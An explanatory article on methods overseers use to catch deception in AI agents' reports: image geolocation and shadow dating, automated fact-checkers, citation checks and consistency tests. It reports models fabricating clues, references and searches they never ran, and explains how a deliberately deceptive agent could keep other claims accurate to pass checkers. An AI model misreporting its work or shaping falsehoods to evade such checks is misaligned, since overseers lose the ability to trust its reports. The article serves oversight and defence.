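# Checking AI claims against outside records to catch deception

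## How investigators establish where and when an image was made

AI agents are AI models that act through tools, such as a browser or an email account, and then report on what they found or did. Their reports can be false. An overseer, meaning a person or organisation responsible for an agent's work, can test a report against outside records, which are evidence that the agent did not write, such as delivery logs, company registers and satellite images. Investigators already check photographs and videos in this way, and an overseer can use the same methods on pictures in an agent's report.

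A photograph usually comes with a claim about where and when it was taken, and either part of that claim can be false even if the photograph is genuine. Investigators use what an image shows to establish where it was taken (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). They compare it with evidence its author did not create, such as maps, satellite archives, weather logs and the position of the sun. The practice predates the internet. Frederick Cook claimed to have been the first person to climb Denali, in 1906, and offered a photograph that he said showed the summit. As Talreja, Diao and colleagues recount in *GeoRC* (2026), his claim was discredited partly because the photograph turned out to show a different mountain.

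### Finding the place

Investigators first list the features in the image that are likely to stay the same from season to season, such as ridgelines, junctions, building outlines, pylons or a minaret. They list crops, foliage and parked vehicles separately, because these change and can later help date the image. Investigators took 19 months to locate the landscape in First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*. The fields in the satellite pictures were different colours from those in the video, and only certain features had stayed the same. Coordinates stored in the image file can shorten the search, but anyone can rewrite them, and Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, warns against relying on them alone.

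The investigator then narrows the region. Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View image comes from, described his method to Georgia Tech (2026). He starts with infrastructure, because roads and electricity poles often look the same throughout a country, and turns to vegetation and architecture once he has the country. In one picture, a white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees resembling eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

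Map databases can automate part of this work. The investigative group Bellingcat (2023) built a search tool on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, which finds places where chosen kinds of feature lie close together. In its worked example, one result led to what was clearly the right junction, although Street View showed the fountain dry and the corner shop under a different name. Volunteers have not mapped everything, so the tool can miss the correct place if the search includes, for example, a tree that nobody entered.

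Once only a few candidate locations remain, the investigator compares them with satellite and street-level pictures. *Building expertise through UGC verification* (UGC stands for user-generated content) describes doing this for a video from the Libyan town of Tiji. The satellite map showed one major road with one mosque on it, and the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall matched the video. The chapter's author could then place the camera and check other details in the rest of the footage. The date of the reference picture also matters. Google Maps stitches together several snapshots of an area, whereas Google Earth lets the user choose imagery by date. Where Google's street-level coverage is thin, another provider may have pictures. First Draft's *Knowing where to look* gives the example of Yandex, which has street pictures of Minsk.

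The last step provides most of the proof. It depends on the image and the place agreeing on details that played no part in the search. If an investigator searched for a main road with a mosque on it, every result will have both, so a match on those two features is almost no evidence. Benjamin Strick and colleagues at BBC Africa Eye checked further details in a video of killings for the film *Anatomy of a Killing*. They first matched the ridgeline in Google Earth, then a kink in the dusty path and the buildings beside it, and then individual trees. The aim was to be able to say "Try and disprove that one," Strick told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

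### Finding the time

Shadows give the hour. Two formulas do the work:

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

Elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. It is zero at the equinoxes and about 23.4° north or south at the solstices. The hour angle is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon, the moment when the sun is highest.

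Suppose a report contains a photograph of a 2.0 m post with a 3.0 m shadow, and gives the place as 52° N, the date as the equinox and the time as 16:00 solar time. The tangent of the sun's elevation is 2.0/3.0, so the elevation is 33.7°. On the equinox the sun's declination is zero, so sin(elevation) = cos(latitude) × cos(hour angle), or 0.555 = 0.616 × cos(hour angle). The hour angle is therefore 25.7°, or about 1 hour 43 minutes from solar noon, which means the photograph was taken at roughly 10:17 or 13:43. This contradicts the report, since at 16:00 the hour angle would be 60°, the elevation 17.9° and the shadow about 6.2 m long, twice the length in the picture.

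Each shadow length occurs once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the investigator also needs the shadow's direction. Here the shadow would point about 31° west of north at 10:17 and the same angle east of north at 13:43. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) lists other conditions for measuring shadows in a picture: a known place and date, an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera, level ground, and a lens without much distortion.

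Shadows give a less precise time near noon, when the sun's height hardly changes. If the 3.0 m in the example were wrong by 10% either way, the answer could lie anywhere from 59 minutes to 2 hours 11 minutes from noon. The same 10% error on the 6.2 m shadow would move the time by only about 12 minutes. In a worked example in Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2*, the measurement gave an elevation of 44° on a day when the sun never rose above 39°, so it could establish only that the time was near midday. Investigators also have to convert between solar time and clock time. Solar noon moves by four minutes for each degree of longitude, and summer time adds an hour. In the far west of Spain in summer, the clock runs about two and a half hours ahead of the sun, so failing to correct for this could hide the entire discrepancy in the example.

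If the time is known but the place is not, the same calculation gives a ring of possible locations around the point where the sun is overhead. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* draws that ring on a world map, with a 20% error band to allow for imprecise inputs. Software can also check a claimed time and place. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 method by Li and colleagues that infers the sun's position from a single shadow and compares it with the position implied by the claimed time and coordinates. The method flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs.

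All this requires knowing the date, or at least having a short list of possible dates, which usually comes from other evidence. Weather records can rule out some dates: a ​picture of a dry street in bright sun was not taken during an hour when the nearest station logged heavy rain. They seldom identify the exact date, since most places have many dry, sunny hours. Construction and vegetation can help establish the earliest and latest possible dates. A picture that shows a finished roof is later than the last dated image of the bare rafters, and one that shows a standing tree is earlier than the first dated image of its stump.

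The earliest archived copy sets a limit on one side only. If a web archive captured the image on 3 March, nobody took it on 4 March, but it could be ten years older. The limit is hard because the archive, and not the uploader, wrote the date. It is also the quickest way to expose an old picture that someone has attached to a new event. (The same archives preserve public traces that AI agents leave.)

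### The Russian defence ministry's pictures of 17 July 2014

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) came down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Four days later, the Russian defence ministry showed the press six satellite photographs as evidence that Ukrainian forces had placed Buk anti-aircraft missile systems near Donetsk. Two of them showed Military Unit A-1428, a Ukrainian base north of the city. A Buk launcher was there in the picture the ministry dated 14 July but not in the one it dated 17 July. Another picture, also dated 17 July, showed two launchers in a field south of the village of Zaroshchenske. Ukraine's security service called the pictures fakes on 30 July, and the ministry published a rebuttal two days later.

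Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) accepted the location of the base but disputed the date. Bellingcat compared the two 17 July pictures with dated Google Earth images and concluded that both were older than the ministry said. One clue, according to The Moscow Times (2015), was that a pool of fluid under a leaking vehicle at the base grew from May to July. The report also stressed signs of digital editing, which are weaker evidence. The file's metadata named Photoshop, but the ministry had added labels to its pictures, which requires some kind of program.

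The stronger test came in June 2015, within weeks of that report. Readers' donations paid for a commercial satellite image of the same base, which the company Digital Globe had collected at 11:08 local time on 17 July. The ministry's picture bore the time 11:32 with no time zone. Whether that meant Kyiv or Moscow time, the two images could lie no more than 36 minutes apart, and they ought to have looked nearly the same. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five differences between the bought image and the ministry's pictures of the base:

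- The Buk launcher and several vehicles near it were still in place. In a series of images from 30 May to 27 July, only the ministry's picture shows them gone.
- Other vehicles in the yard stood where Google Earth has them on 2 and 21 July. In the ministry's pictures they stand where they had stood in April and May.
- A patch of vegetation in the ministry's "14 July" picture had already disappeared by 2 July.
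- Large areas of worn grass in the ministry's pictures match an image of 30 May almost exactly and are absent from all the July images.
- Plough marks beside the base, visible before and after 17 July, are missing from the ministry's picture of that part of the site.

Bellingcat used the vegetation to narrow down the true date of the ministry's picture. A gap in the vegetation appears in the picture and in a Google Earth image of 19 June, but not in the image of 30 May. The ministry's picture was therefore taken after 30 May and before 2 July, and Bellingcat settled on early June.

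The ministry had already answered the earlier accusations by saying its pictures were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". Bellingcat took this as proof that the wrong dates were deliberate, which goes further than the evidence, because an institution may stand by a mistake it has not looked into. Whatever the ministry's motives, the dating rests on several unrelated details (grass, ploughing and parked trucks) that all point to the same few weeks, and on reference images from a company with its own catalogue.

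A contributor to the Metabunk forum thread *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine* reasonably objected that Bellingcat had released only small crops of the image it bought, so outsiders could not check its date by comparing the cloud cover with other satellites' pictures of that morning. Bellingcat did print the catalogue number, so a sceptic can check with the seller. In 2016 the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis examined the Russian defence ministry's pictures with separate forensic software. According to KHPG, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, said the analysis found that clouds and launchers had been added.

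The misdating disproves the claim that these pictures show the base and the field on 17 July. It does not establish who fired the missile.

### How well AI models do it

Much of this work can now be automated. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested several models on 6,000 geotagged Flickr photographs, with the tags hidden and no search or other tools. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports the results alongside figures for human GeoGuessr players from an earlier study.

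| Who located the images | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players, top 0.01% | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

The human players could move around in Street View scenes, so their results are only loosely comparable with the models'. A further run on photographs newer than the models' training data gave a similar spread, so memorised pictures are an unlikely explanation. For checking claims, the right-hand column matters more than the median. Even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on three out of four photographs.

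In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two other models that autumn. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photographs within 1 km of the true location and 54.9% within 200 km, compared with 17.2% and 40.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. On 5,000 roadside images, the shares within 1 km dropped to 7.0% and 6.1%, and some of those hits may have come from reading GPS coordinates, which were printed in 274 of the images.

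The study's main finding is that the specialised geolocation tools that used to top the rankings had partly learned to recognise the photographer. In most of the standard benchmarks, the majority of test photographs come from people whose other pictures are in the tools' reference data. When the team removed those photographers' pictures from the database, the leading tool placed 12.1% of test photographs within 1 km of their true location, compared with 25.1% when it used an equally large database that still contained them. This matters when choosing a checking tool from a leaderboard, because the tool loses this advantage when the photograph comes from an unknown uploader.

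Scores also vary by region and by release. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images. The models scored up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others, and web search did not reliably help when the picture held few clues. In Bellingcat's August 2025 rerun of its own trial, published in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode ranked first and GPT-5 ranked below an older OpenAI model. Dates are harder to establish than places. In the 2025 experiment in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, models that got the location wrong often got the date wrong too, because later steps built on the first mistake.

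An overseer will more often need to confirm a claimed place than to identify an unknown one, and the models are much weaker at confirming. Zhang and Wang showed five models a street photograph with the name of a place and asked whether the picture was taken within 150 m of it. The models accepted 37.7% of the false claims, and they gave a confidence of 0.8 or more for 83.8% of those wrong acceptances. When the true location was one street away, at 150 to 300 m, none of the five reached the conventional threshold for telling true claims from false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13.1% of false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. False acceptances fell to 5.0% when the photograph was replaced with one from another continent, so the models do use the picture, but they can't use it to tell nearby streets apart.

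In a variant of the same experiment, the user volunteers a rough location, "I took this photo near X", and the model has to name the exact spot. At sites where the image contained few clues to its location, the median answer was as far from the truth as the hint was, as would happen if the model had simply repeated the hint. A model that agrees with a location it has been told may therefore add no information. An overseer does better to withhold the claimed location, ask the model for candidates, and compare them with the claim separately.

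The models' explanations need to be checked separately from their answers. Talreja and colleagues had three expert players, including Casapu, write down the clues they used to locate 500 scenes, then scored the models' explanations against theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91.2% of the time, while the experts ranged from 90.0% to 97.3%. The best model's explanations scored about 44 out of 100, while the experts' explanations averaged about 57 when compared with one another. The models treated a roadside post in Czechia as proof that the scene was in Germany, described signs and buildings that were not in the picture, and cited blue sky as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the exact location by searching Google Maps, which it had no access to.

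James Hays, one of the paper's authors, thinks the models recognise a place all at once and then go "hunting for evidence to support that", some of it true and some invented. If he is right, the clues a model lists do not show how it reached its answer, but each clue can still be checked. The models can also detect false evidence supplied by other people. Simon Willison describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 read planted GPS data that put a photograph in suburban Bangkok, but said the scene was plainly Andean.

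The knowledge that lets a model work out where and when a photo was taken also lets it invent details that fit. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the city and country but no image and asked it for the visual clues. Its invented clues scored 18, not far below the 22 to 29 scored by small open-weight models that had seen the picture. An AI agent reporting on a site visit nobody made can describe the right style of signpost for Galicia. It can also calculate that a 2.0 m post at 52° N casts a 6.2 m shadow at 16:00 on the equinox, and image generators can make pictures that are consistent with such details. Because a model can produce these details from general knowledge, getting them right is weak evidence that anyone was there. A better test is to check a detail that only a fresh look would reveal and that the overseer can confirm from another source, such as the new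 name over a corner shop or the plough marks in a field that week.

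## Testing factual statements against public sources

People can also check the text of an AI agent's report against outside records. Suppose an agent that vets suppliers writes: "Norvale Freight Ltd has operated since 2016. Its only director is Jane Marsh, and it filed its latest accounts on time." Anyone with access to the national company register could check this in a few minutes. But a long report may contain hundreds of such claims, so researchers have built programs to check them, usually with a language model at every step. These programs split the text into single claims, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, choose those worth checking, search for sources, judge whether the sources support each claim, and add up the verdicts.

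Most tests of factual statements against public sources derive from a method presented by Min, Krishna and colleagues in 2023. *FActScore* asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and looked for them in English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

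Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also automated it. The best automatic version for each chatbot came within two percentage points of the human score. That score is an average, so wrongly passing a false fact and wrongly failing a true one cancel out. The evaluator that was better at judging individual facts gave less accurate overall scores for two of the three chatbots, because most of its mistakes were wrongly marking facts as "supported". An overseer checking a single claim can't rely on errors cancelling out.

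FActScore checks factual statements against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both methods with the majority vote of three people on 786 facts from biographies. SAFE matched the majority vote on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per text. The team also tested its own program, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only if that fails. BAFE matched the majority vote on 89.3% of the facts, took seven minutes and cost about $0.07 per text. However, biographies are easy to check, and the same methods do much worse on research reports.

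### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Current models seldom misstate a sentence when they split it into separate claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 split claims, of which one misstated the original and 13 made no sense without their context. The more serious problem is that splitting can remove the false part of a sentence. For example, "Its only director is Jane Marsh" easily becomes "Jane Marsh is a director of Norvale Freight", which drops the word "only". The register will confirm the second version even if the company has another director whom the agent is hiding.

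Splitting a text into separate claims also removes the links between facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) discusses a sentence in which a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without testing whether one led to the other. Splitting can also turn a statement into a true one that the text never made, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the text then gets credit for it.

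The next step is to add the information each claim needs to be understood alone. "It filed its latest accounts on time" needs the company's name, and preferably its registration number, since a register may hold several companies with nearly the same name. It also needs a date, or "latest" has no fixed meaning. If the report leaves these out, the program has to guess and may check the wrong company's filings. *TriQua* (2026) found that the claims VeriScore extracted were the most likely to make sense alone but were less often faithful to the source text.

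SAFE also has a step for discarding irrelevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE's splitting step also produces trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number". Their replacement, VeriScore, uses neighbouring sentences as context when extracting claims and keeps only claims that can be checked against evidence. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5. Other successors focus on particular steps. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), Factcheck-Bench evaluates splitting, rewriting, retrieval and verification separately, and Claimify handles ambiguous sentences.

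None of these programs takes into account the decision the overseer is about to make. For someone approving a payment to Norvale, the number of directors may matter far more than the founding year, so it is safer to mark the claims that matter to the decision by hand before the program selects any.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

FActScore checked statements only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it therefore rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the director's name was on the film's page, not Flaherty's. SAFE and VeriScore search the web but use only the search-engine snippets. A snippet about Norvale might come from a business directory that copied the register two years ago, before a second director joined.

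Limited access to sources is another obstacle. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. A published review had already identified 102 such articles, and the five tools together named 57. When two of the tools repeated the search with a university library login, Codex rose from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. One publisher's website had allowed Codex but blocked Claude Code. One journal's older articles were online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. "No source found" may therefore reflect the tool's permissions more than the state of the evidence, so a checker should list the records it managed to open.

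Once the program has evidence, it labels each claim. Song and colleagues call a claim supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with at least one part and nothing backs that part, and inconclusive otherwise. Using search results, their annotators labelled 320 claims and found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues then read the full pages behind the search snippets for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which confirmed one. More searching found weak evidence against another.

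Because contradictions were rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" category, and later work has often done the same. This is reasonable for ranking chatbots but bad for catching deception. The agent's claim is false if the register names a second director, but the overseer learns nothing about Norvale if the register's website is down. The rule "Failed acquisition is not contradiction," from a checking prompt printed in *CompareDR* (2026), correctly separates the two cases.

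The older checkers perform poorly on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 claims from AI-written research reports in five fields. SAFE judged 55.9% correctly and VeriScore 52.5%, both running on GPT-4.1. By the paper's counts, about 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have beaten both. SAFE usually erred by rejecting a true claim because no snippet stated it outright, and it confirmed only 40.6% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team used as a checker, accepted too many claims. It confirmed 98.9% of the supported ones, but a third of all the claims it confirmed were unsupported.

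The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the entire report for context, retrieves documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be too high because the team had revised the benchmark's answers partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's own objections, with human experts ruling on each. On two older benchmarks that it had not influenced, DeepFact-Eval initially agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels. The team reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to faulty or ambiguous labels.

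### From verdicts to a score

FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are supported, so a chatbot can do well by writing very little. SAFE's score also rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims:

precision = supported / (supported + unsupported)

recall = min(supported / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. The last line is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

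With K = 64, an answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80, a recall of 40/64 = 0.625 and a score of 0.70. Adding 24 trivial truths, such as "Norvale Freight is a company", raises precision to 64/74 = 0.86, recall to 1 and the score to 0.93, although all ten unsupported claims are still there. Splitters produce this sort of padding on their own. Song and colleagues show an example in which SAFE lists four separate claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

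The score depends as much on the choice of K as on the quality of the text. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo a score of 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. VeriScore sets K for each subject area to the median number of claims in the answers being tested. Scores with different values of K are therefore not comparable. An overseer who wants to know whether a report is accurate should ask for the precision and the list of failures.

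Checking claims also takes time and computation. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical 14-sentence answer yields 23 claims, and VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check them, which takes about 100 seconds.

### Three tests for a citation

Research agents usually cite sources for their claims, but a citation alone proves very little. In the biographies that Min and colleagues examined, PerplexityAI supplied citations for 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. The overseer has to check separately that the source exists, that it contains what the report attributes to it, and that it is reliable.

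The easiest claim to check is that a cited paper exists. In the procedure described in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), the checker looks up the reference's DOI, a permanent identifier, in the Crossref registry and compares the title, first author, year and journal. If the DOI doesn't work, the checker tries the link. The reference is then classified as a perfect match, a real paper with some wrong details, or a fabrication. The lookup is necessary because invented references can include plausible details. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a test of three chatbots on 93 questions, Grok 3 invented 15 articles and gave 11 of them a title, year, first author and journal. Automated lookups also raise false alarms. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used one in 2026 to reject papers with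 invented references and reported a significant false-positive rate.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a web link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had never saved a copy. By that test, two research agents from 2025 had invented 10.7% of their 15,430 links, and eight models with ordinary web search had invented 4.8% of their 7,839. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Some of these pages may once have existed, since the archive doesn't hold everything. Giving three newer models a link checker to use while writing cut confirmed dead links to under 1% for each model. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

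Invented references are becoming less common. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran seven research agents five times each, and five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no references. Invented references are more likely in long lists. In a cardiology test, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. In a further test with longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry.

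Models do much worse on the second test. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions, then fetched the cited pages and asked a language model to compare them with the claims. Results for six of the models show where the citations fail:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
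| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The models' citations supported their claims less often when the models did more research. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who clicked on a few would have noticed nothing wrong. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) had already reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across research systems.

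These figures don't mean that half the claims are false. Onweller and colleagues failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models extracts from medical guidelines and 222 questions, with instructions to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. When the team searched the same extracts for better quotations, that figure rose to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from poor quoting of sources that did contain the evidence. An overseer should look first at the remaining 15% or so of claims, which still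 lacked full support.

Models sometimes misdescribe real papers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models received real papers and reported whether earlier work had already addressed a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they withdrew 21 of those 26 and kept nine of the 12 correct ones. This suggests that asking a model to reread its source is useful, assuming the model is aiming for accuracy.

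Errors also enter as text passes between the parts of a research system. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced these errors through three open-source systems on 20 tasks. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while most components that combined material had much higher error rates. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the component that wrote the reports. About 31% of that component's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The automatic judge that produced these figures matched human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

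A source can pass both tests and still be wrong. A retracted paper, for example, exists and may contain exactly what the report attributes to it. Company registers have a similar weakness, because companies supply much of the information themselves. Somebody may also have planted the source for the agent to find. Huang and colleagues point out that citation checks treat support from one text as support from the field, even though the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The prompt in *CompareDR* therefore requires two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether all the evidence does, and it forbids using other sources to make up for a bad citation.

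### Why a high score is weak evidence of honesty

Designers built these tools to find mistakes, which follow patterns. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and that errors became more frequent later in a text. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision dropped from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, mainly because the longer texts exhausted the facts the model could reliably recall. A checker looking for mistakes can therefore concentrate on obscure subjects and late paragraphs. Deliberate falsehoods, however, appear wherever they are useful to the deceiver, who has good reason to keep everything else accurate.

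If the agent's report on Norvale contains 50 claims and the only false one is that Jane Marsh is the sole director, its precision is 98%. A careful, honest agent that got one postcode wrong would have the same score. FActScore gives every fact equal weight by design, and Min and colleagues warn that it may not suit human-written text that contains deception. Adding true statements chosen to mislead would raise the score further.

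An overseer also cannot assume that the checker will catch the one false claim. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They altered sentences from real research reports to make them wrong, then hid 120 of these, along with 23 correct sentences, among the claims they gave to specialists with doctoral-level training in the relevant fields. The specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the planted falsehoods, even if they also misjudged every correct sentence. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 did better on the benchmark as a whole, but its published scores imply that it accepted nearly one in five unsupported claims.

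The specialists improved to 90.9% over three rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from successively stronger AI checkers. They abandoned a right answer because of a wrong verdict in only 2.8% of cases. This suggests that the program should gather evidence for each claim that matters to the decision, and a person should read it. For Norvale, someone should open the register entry and count the directors.

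## Using consistency when no record settles the claim

Some claims have no record to check them against, or none yet. Suppose an AI agent that books freight with Norvale reports that a customs officer approved a consignment by phone, and that the goods will probably reach the port by Friday. Nobody logged the call, and it is not yet Friday. The overseer can still compare the agent's statements with one another. If the agent says the officer called at 14:00 but says elsewhere that the phone line was down from noon until 15:00, at least one of those statements is false, though the comparison doesn't show which.

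A contradiction proves an error, but agreement doesn't show that either statement is true, because a completely false story can still be consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly consistent but certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The same limit applies when several AI models grade the same work. If two graders disagree about which tasks a model completed, they cannot both be entirely right, so an overseer can raise an alarm without knowing the correct answers (Corrada-Emmanuel, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, 2025). But logic alone can never detect graders who agree and are wrong, according to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025).

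A contradiction doesn't prove deception, since models often contradict themselves when they have no reason to lie. It mainly shows the overseer where to look harder.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose the overseer asks the freight agent three questions in separate sessions. The agent puts the chance that the goods reach the port by Friday (A) at 0.7. It puts the chance that customs clears them by Monday, if they do arrive by Friday (B given A), at 0.8. It puts the chance of both at 0.4. But probability theory requires:

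P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If the agent had to trade at its own prices, a bettor could profit from the gap. The bettor pays the agent £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if both events happen. To cover the risk, the bettor sells the agent a £100 ticket on B for £80, refunded if A doesn't happen, and four-fifths of a £100 ticket on A for £56.

| Bet | At the start | A and B happen | Only A happens | A fails |
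|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "A and B" | −£40 | +£100 | £0 | £0 |
| Sell "B given A" | +£80 | −£100 | £0 | −£80 |
| Sell four-fifths of "A" | +£56 | −£80 | −£80 | £0 |
| Bettor's final profit | | £16 | £16 | £16 |

The bettor makes £16 whatever happens, which matches the gap of 0.16 between 0.56 and 0.40. Statisticians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent. The overseer can do this calculation immediately, without knowing any outcomes. It can't show which answer is wrong, though, because raising the third number to 0.56, lowering the first to 0.5 or lowering the second to about 0.57 would each close the gap.

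### Checking models that outperform their judges

Consistency checks are most useful when the overseer can't judge the answers directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) started with chess, where programs play far better than any person who might check them. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, playing the move Leela recommended cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

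Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. An overseer who asks a few random questions may therefore miss contradictions that a targeted search would find.

The team also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite had a sum more than 0.2 away from one. It failed a check based on Bayes' rule, which relates P(A given B) to P(B given A), in 58.8% of cases. The second check was much stricter because the team took the square root of the gap before applying the same 0.2 threshold, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a failure. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

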